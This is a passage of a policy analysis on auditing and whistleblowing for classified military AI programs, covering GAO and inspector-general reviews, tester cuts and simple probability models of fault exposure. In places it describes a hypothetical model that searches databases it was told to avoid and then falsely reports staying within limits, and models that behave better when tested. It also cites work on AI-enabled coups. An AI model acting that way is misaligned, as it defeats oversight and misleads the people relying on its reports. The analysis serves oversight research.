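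An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where companies and the government would share classified information about dangers such as biological weapons and test AI models for those dangers. The center would bring together people with security clearances who understand AI, whom inspectors general may lack. But its purpose is to pool knowledge about threats, so Congress would have to give it a separate mandate to hear complaints about the government's own programs. The Pentagon also plans a working group of leaders from AI labs, cloud companies and the department, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. Because its members would be leaders, the group would be a poor place to report problems with leaders' decisions.

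AIWI would go further and protect employees who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This seems reasonable for ordinary company secrets, but the security objection is very strong for classified programs, because publication informs foreign governments as well as voters and can't be undone.

A more modest change would be to put a few AI specialists, cleared in advance, in the offices of the ICIG and the Pentagon's inspector general. These specialists could take a report from any of the five people and rerun the test. Officials would worry about leaks, as they do with GAO's audits. They could also object that a spy might file a complaint to learn how the government responds, and a company might fear that a reviewer would later work for a competitor.

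The objection that applies especially to AI is that an office collecting reports from every program would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence, because a precise account of how a model deceives its testers also shows how to exploit it. The specialists could avoid this by leaving each report in its original program and traveling there to read it. But the same few companies supply models to many programs, and if nobody could compare the reports, several programs could find the same fault in the same model without learning of each other's findings.

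## What auditors have been able to see of military AI

GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general don't need a complaint to examine a secret program, but they must know it exists, get its records and have people who can understand them. Their published reports on military AI mostly cover policies, contracts and staffing, and include little about how any particular model behaves.

### Ten projects out of 378

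GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examines how well the Pentagon follows Responsible AI, its approach to safe and trustworthy AI. Senators asked for the review in a report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill. The approach is based on six tenets from a 2021 memo, which call for oversight, verification and "real-time monitoring", among other things. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

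GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, asking each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten organizations as the five military services, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included software that recognizes targets automatically. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so the survey covered fewer than 3 percent of them. GAO warned that the sample can't show how common the answers are across the Pentagon.

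Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, while the other seven said someone would.

The first answer is less alarming than it looks, because a team that has identified risks has at least looked for them, and the four teams that reported none may have looked less hard. The second is ambiguous. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) takes it to mean that none of those projects' requirements matched the tenets, which could happen because nobody thought to include them. The third is the most worrying, because a fault that appears only in real use will go unnoticed if nobody is monitoring the system.

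Press accounts of the review don't explain how GAO or the components picked the ten projects, or whether any were classified. If the components chose their own, they may have avoided their most troubled or most secret projects. At least one component, the Marine Corps, did mention classified work, reporting that the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment.

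The survey answers are also fairly old. GAO collected them from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy and before the agreements that put more commercial models on classified networks. GAO updated its project summaries through March 2026, but the survey can't show how officials would answer now.

Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office responsible for the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. Officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four components said that working with others would have helped them solve problems they had during that period. By April 2026 the department had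 not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI.

GAO recommended giving the council a charter and dealing with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by October 22. Hegseth had argued in January that staffing and committee cycles lasting months or years were unacceptable in a military race. The council's record partly supports him, since a committee that doesn't meet delays people without protecting anyone. But his argument leaves open who should check the systems instead.

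### The missing classified programs

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier report with the same main title, found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI work left out classified activities. Officials told GAO they would add these in later phases. GAO recommended that the Pentagon draft a roadmap for producing a complete inventory for Congress and the department's leaders.

GAO has since closed that recommendation as implemented, although the Pentagon supplied only a plan. After an October 2023 executive order on AI, the White House budget office asked the department how it would track its AI investments, and GAO accepted the roadmap the department sent in reply. GAO's public record of the recommendation doesn't mention anyone adding the classified work. In 2026 officials said that the figure of 378 came from the data they had and that the true total was probably higher.

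So there is no good public evidence that the gap has closed. The Defense Department may keep a separate classified list, but outsiders would not know. GAO noted in 2025 that the department is exempt from submitting the AI inventory required of other agencies, so outsiders cannot use one to check.

An auditor can't choose to examine a program that isn't on the list. Someone else, such as an employee or one of the few lawmakers who know about the program, has to name it. GAO doesn't receive the advance notice of new special access programs. Even if it did, an existing program that starts using a language model might not count as new.

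### What the inspector general has examined

The Defense Department's inspector general has staff trained to work on special access programs and is better placed than GAO to examine secret AI. The office has examined some, but very little of what it found is public.

Maven, a flagship Pentagon project begun in 2017, uses AI to find and identify objects in images and video. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG, which now also calls itself DoW OIG) has published two classified evaluations of it. *Evaluation of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* came out in 2019, and *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* followed in February 2026. The 2026 evaluation contains one recommendation, which is also classified, and DoD OIG lists no redacted version.

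The office started the later evaluation on its own initiative in September 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA’s Maven integration*, and took 17 months to finish it. But the Pentagon discusses Maven openly, so the evaluation doesn't show that the office would have found a program that nobody discusses.

The public reviews mostly concern management. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* found that Maven's managers had not documented how they monitored its contracts. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) work was meant to cover the office's policies and the AI products it bought or developed. The evaluators found that a directive defining the office's role, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. They then limited the review to strategy and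 policy and left the AI products unexamined, to be covered in a possible later evaluation. This order was reasonable, since it is hard to hold an office to duties that nobody has defined.

Another audit came closer to a technical inspection. According to MeriTalk, it found that the same office had failed to put several required controls on the connections between Advana, the department's main data platform, and the systems that feed it. This is a security weakness in the infrastructure around AI, and auditors didn't need to test a model to find it.

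DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), announced in June 2026, will check whether officials have acted on recommendations from five earlier reports. These include the second Maven evaluation, a classified 2023 review of how defense intelligence agencies use software that processes human language, and two reports on quantum technology. The follow-up may establish whether offices kept their promises, but its stated aim doesn't include new tests of AI systems.

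### Fewer independent testers

Auditors don't usually test weapons themselves, so they depend heavily on the records that testers leave. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. By September it was back to 45, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which describes a GAO report released that June.

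The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for several years. Some had finished testing, and the Pentagon had canceled or merged others. But the remaining staff told GAO that each of them now covered more programs, often outside their fields. The reorganization also eliminated the unit that handled emerging technologies, though the office set up new units for cyber and space.

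Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. He has defended the wider drive for speed by saying that the Pentagon means to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This is a serious argument, because troops who wait years for a weapon are in danger too, but it works best for faults that users will notice and report. A model that hides its faults from its users is poorly suited to testing in the field.

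GAO warned that weapons might now reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though it identified no case of this. Missing documentation also limits auditors, because GAO cannot request results from a test that nobody ran. When a test was run, the data may sit in a system that a contractor manages, and GAO suggested that lawmakers consider whether the testing office needs its own system. The cuts also affect complaints, because as testers leave, fewer people outside the program's management are in a position to see a problem and report it.

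### What it would take to find a dangerous model

An auditor would need several kinds of records to detect the fault in the earlier example, in which a model searches databases it was told to leave alone and then reports that it stayed within its limits.

| Record | What it could show | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Test results with full transcripts | How often the model misreported its searches | The model behaves better when it detects a test |
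| Training and deployment records | Which version the unit uses, how the company adapted it and which databases it can reach | The company may hold some of them and treat them as trade secrets |
| Logs of real use, kept by a separate system | What the model actually searched | They exist only if someone set up the logging in advance |
| Incident reports | Whether users noticed something wrong and what managers did about it | Users may never learn that the model misled them |

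The logs matter most for this fault because an auditor could expose it by comparing them with the model's own reports, without knowing why the model behaves as it does. Financial auditors similarly check a company's books against its bank statements. To find out how serious the problem was, the auditor would also want to rerun the tests on the same version of the model, inside the program's own network.

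The Pentagon itself may not have access to some of these records. In GAO's October survey, the Air Force complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including the Defense Department. None of the four was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms to use for data rights or testing. If a contract doesn't give the government the training records, an agency may be unable to provide them to an auditor even if it wants to cooperate fully.

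GAO has an AI accountability framework that covers many of the same topics. It describes good practice for agencies, from a system's design through to continuous monitoring, under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. But auditors can apply it at very different depths. To check monitoring, for example, an auditor could confirm that a project has a monitoring plan or read six months of logs.

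GAO closed one of its 2022 recommendations after the Pentagon included the framework's four principles, one of which is monitoring, in its 2023 AI strategy. But less than two years later, three of the ten officials in GAO's survey didn't know whether their systems' output would be monitored.

The October review audited compliance, as the senators had asked. It can establish that an office is short of staff or that a project ignored the six tenets. But a project could follow all six and still deploy a model that deceives its testers, or ignore the paperwork and have a harmless model. Compliance audits still make faults easier to find because they push agencies to keep records. If the rules require managers to report failed tests, even an auditor who knows little about AI could notice that failures in the test logs are missing from the final report.

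Examining military AI more closely takes specialists, and the government is short of them. Officials told GAO in its review of AI purchases that they had trouble getting the technical experts they needed even to evaluate companies' proposals. GAO (2023) had earlier found that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify its AI workforce.

GAO is still building its own AI expertise. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, rates the agency as "foundational" or "developing", rather than "advanced", in all five areas it covers. These ratings mainly concern how GAO uses AI in its own work, so they are an imperfect guide to how well it could audit someone else's model. GAO restored the post of chief technology officer only in June 2026, and its training center is still developing AI courses. It does have a laboratory for trying out AI tools and a staff network, set up in 2023, with working groups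 on auditing agencies' AI. It wants its staff to learn the latest methods for such audits, including how to assess safety.

GAO could also get help from the outside experts it already consults in universities and industry. To work on a secret program, each expert would need a security clearance and approval for access to it. Many of the people who know a commercial model best also work for the company that sells it.

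## Estimating the chance that a problem surfaces

Nobody can count the problems that stay hidden in secret programs, but a simple model can show which obstacles matter most. Its probabilities are illustrative guesses, so the comparisons between them are more useful than the totals.

### One complaint, six steps

Suppose a secret program has a serious fault that Congress can learn about only from an insider's complaint. The table lists legal coverage as a separate step. Each guess is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded.

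| Step | Guess | Whole route if this step improves by 0.1 | Whole route if this step never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the fault | 0.8 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| A witness is willing to report it | 0.5 | 0.081 | 0.134 |
| The law covers the report | 0.8 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| The inspector general believes it | 0.6 | 0.078 | 0.112 |
| The agency head passes it on | 0.7 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| Congress acts | 0.5 | 0.081 | 0.134 |

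Multiplying the six guesses gives 0.067, or about 7 successes in 100 complaints, even though none of the steps looks hopeless on its own. A committee would receive about 13 of the 100 complaints and act on half of them.

A small improvement helps about equally at any step. Large gains are possible only at the weakest steps, which here are people's willingness to report and action by Congress. Most of the changes Congress has made or considered since 2019 concern legal coverage and passing complaints on. Even if both worked perfectly, the route would succeed only 12 times in 100. The changes may still be worth making, because Congress can write a deadline into law much more easily than it can make people less afraid.

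There is a little evidence for the middle of the table. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Whistleblower Law Has Been Used Infrequently* quotes a 2009 report by the DNI's inspector general, which counted ten complaints under the ICWPA in the law's first ten years. Inspectors general found three of them credible and urgent, and notified Congress of all three. If the chance of being believed is 0.3 and the chance of being passed on is 1.0, the model gives about 5 successes in 100. But 0.3 is probably too low, because the model assumes a real problem and some of the rejected complaints may not have involved a serious one.

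### What surveys show about willingness

The best detailed figures on who reports what are old. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) used a 2010 survey of more than 40,000 federal employees. Eleven percent had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year, and 35 percent of those witnesses reported it to nobody. A third told their immediate supervisor, but only 5.1 percent told an inspector general, 1.8 percent a member of Congress or congressional aide, and 0.6 percent GAO.

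For a single witness, 0.5 looks much too high. It is more reasonable as the chance that at least one of several witnesses reports. If each has a 5.1 percent chance of going to an inspector general and they decide independently, it takes 14 witnesses to make a report more likely than not. With five witnesses, the chance is 0.23. Colleagues who fear the same manager don't decide independently, which would lower the chance that any of them reports.

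The 2010 numbers may still understate what people would do about a dangerous weapon. Most of the wrongdoing in the survey was waste, and some supervisors presumably fixed what they heard about. Of the employees surveyed, 97 percent said that a danger to people's lives would be important in deciding whether to report. More would weigh whether they had enough proof (74 percent) than whether they might be suspended, demoted or fired (37 percent). Proof is especially hard to get in a compartmented program.

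Fear of punishment has probably grown since then. The Partnership for Public Service surveyed 11,083 federal employees in November and December 2025, and only 22.5 percent were confident that they could report a violation without retribution. *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026), a news report, compares this with 71.9 percent in the government's 2024 survey. The Partnership warns against direct comparison, because it lacked the government's employee lists and used a different method. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap of nearly 50 points, but the true size of the decline is unknown.

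The 2025 survey also left out contractors and active-duty troops (Partnership for Public Service, *Data Dashboard*), so it doesn't cover three of the five people in the earlier example. Better data may not come soon, because the government's personnel office canceled its own survey in 2025 and formally replaced it with shorter ones run by each agency in November 2026 (Wagner, 2026, *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys*).

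Working on national security doesn't seem to have made people more afraid of reprisal before 2025. At the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs Pentagon networks, 78 percent of those who answered the question said they could disclose a violation without fear of reprisal, according to DISA's *Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey Results*, though about half the staff didn't take part in the survey.

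Training might be a fairly inexpensive way to make employees more willing to report problems. In the 2010 survey, 74 percent of employees whose agency had taught them their rights thought the protections against reprisal were adequate, compared with 14 percent of those whose agency hadn't. Some of that difference may arise because well-run agencies both train their staff and treat them better. The NSA has room to improve. In August, Wagner (2026) reported in *Watchdog* that a watchdog had found that the NSA's secrecy agreements don't comply with whistleblower law and that the agency fails to teach staff their rights.

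How leaders treat one whistleblower can also affect others. Whistleblower Network News' *Attacks on civil servants make some wary of blowing the whistle* (2019) describes a late 2019 poll of nearly 700 federal workers. Nearly 35 percent said the attacks on that year's whistleblower had made them less likely to report wrongdoing.

### When one official can close several routes

Suppose the fault could also be exposed by a GAO audit, with a chance of 0.05, or by an inspector general's own inquiry, with a chance of 0.10. If the three routes fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all of them fail is 0.93 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.80. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 0.20, nearly three times the complaint's 0.07 chance alone.

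But the routes often fail for the same reason. An agency head who controlled the program's read-in list, gave complainants the security direction they need and could remove the inspector general would be able to keep auditors out, leave a complainant waiting and replace an inspector general who persisted. Real officials hold some of these powers together. The DNI, for example, gives the security direction for complaints made to the ICIG, can halt the ICIG's inquiries and decides what information from the DNI's own office GAO may see, though only the President can dismiss the ICIG.

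Suppose that in 40 cases out of 100 such an official wants to hide the problem and always succeeds, and that the 20 percent chance applies to the other 60. The overall chance falls to about 12 in 100. (If the three starting figures were averages from real cases, they would already include the blocked ones. The total would then stay close to 20, but every success would come from the 60 cases that nobody wanted to hide.)

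The shared obstacle also makes a new route more valuable if the same official can't close it. A fourth route with a 0.10 chance of success would raise the total from 12 to 17 in 100 if that official could close it, and to 21 if not, because it could still work in the 40 cases where the others are blocked. The ICIG's duty to tell the committees about an unresolved dispute with the DNI is a modest example of an independent route.

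Routes can fail together even when no one is hiding anything. If the only engineer who understood the test logs has left, a complaint, an inquiry and an audit all become less likely to reveal the fault. One route can also help another succeed, because a good complaint may prompt an inspector general's inquiry, which may persuade a committee to request an audit.

### How long a secret lasts

The step model leaves out time and barely accounts for a program's size. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) offers a formula that includes both. Grimes wanted to test claims such as a faked moon landing, which would have required a great many people to keep quiet for decades.

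If N people know a secret and each has a chance p per year of exposing it, the expected number of exposures over t years is about N × p × t. If exposures are rare and independent, the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−Npt). Grimes's full formula is slightly different but gives almost the same answer when N × p is small.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM program for collecting internet communications, the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that by the time each became public, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. PRISM, which involved 30,000 people and stayed secret for six years, gave the lowest value of p, 4.09 in a million, which his formula reproduces. The FBI case, which involved 500 people and also stayed secret for six years, gave a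 value 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest value to favor the secret-keepers.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in five years, lowest p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | About 10% | Over 95% |
| 200 | 0.4% | About 22% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.6% |

For 5,000 people, N × p × t is 5,000 × 0.00000409 × 5, or about 0.10, which gives the 10 percent in the table. With 200 people, the chance is about 25 times smaller. Whichever value of p is right, a small program can stay secret far longer than a large one.

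In March 2016 Grimes published *Correction*, which fixed an error in his formula for groups whose size changes, for example because members die. The formula had implied that the chance of a secret ever having come out could fall over time. He notes that the results for groups of constant size still stand, and the figures above are for such groups.

The value of p is a bigger problem than the formula. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes relied on three very different cases, all of them exposed, and that nobody knows how many secrets have been kept. Using only exposed cases probably makes p too high. Grimes acknowledged the risk but thought his cautious choices elsewhere outweighed it.

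One of those choices was to count whole workforces. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case were the NSA's entire staff, and Grimes expected that far fewer knew about the program. If only 300 did, p would be a hundred times higher, and the chance of exposure for 200 people over five years would rise from 0.4 percent to about a third. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to predict whether any particular program will be exposed.

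Hagen also disputes the assumption that a single leak is enough. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded, and Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, revealed his company's cooperation with the NSA in 2006 with little effect. Edward Snowden had documents to prove what he said.

Grimes's p combines accidental slips, leaks to the press and authorized reports, which is its most important limitation for judging lawful channels. Snowden gave classified documents to reporters, while Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic work, had written hundreds of letters to his superiors. The rate for lawful reports alone must be lower than the rate for all exposures, whatever that is.

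### What AI changes

AI could reduce the number of people in a position to report wrongdoing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The summary *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators now rely on other people to stay in power. Forethought is concerned with seizures of power using AI more capable than today's top experts, but the argument also applies to ordinary wrongdoing, because every analyst or tester a program needs is a possible witness.

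The 2010 reporting rate gives a rough idea of the effect of having fewer witnesses. With 14 witnesses, each with a 5.1 percent chance of telling an inspector general, the complaint route succeeds about 7 times in 100, as before. If AI takes over most of the work and leaves five witnesses, the route succeeds about 3 times in 100, and with two witnesses, about once. Automatic logs could make up for part of the loss, but only if someone outside the program's management reads them.

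Evidence about AI is also harder to judge than evidence of a missing gold bar, especially if the inspector general has no AI specialist. The complaint procedure takes weeks even when every official acts on time. In those weeks, a unit could use a faulty model to suggest many targets, or the managers could install a new version and declare the problem solved.

On the other hand, people who build AI seem unusually willing to speak up, as Jacob Coxon and others at Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. An engineer with strong views on safety might report a fault that a typical contractor employee would leave for someone else to report.

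This advantage could shrink in secret work, where talking to a reporter could lead to prison. Engineers with the strongest objections may also refuse to join secret programs. And the Pentagon can choose suppliers that accept its terms, as its break with Anthropic showed.

Two more sets of guesses show how far these considerations could move the result for a complaint about a classified AI program.

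| Step | Few witnesses, unclear evidence | Original guess | Committed staff, clear evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Willingness | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Legal coverage | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Being believed | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Being passed on | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Action by Congress | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Whole route | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.22 |

The estimated chance that a complaint succeeds ranges from less than 1 in 100 to about 22 in 100, although no single guess in the table is extreme. Willingness makes the largest difference, with a factor of four between the outer columns.
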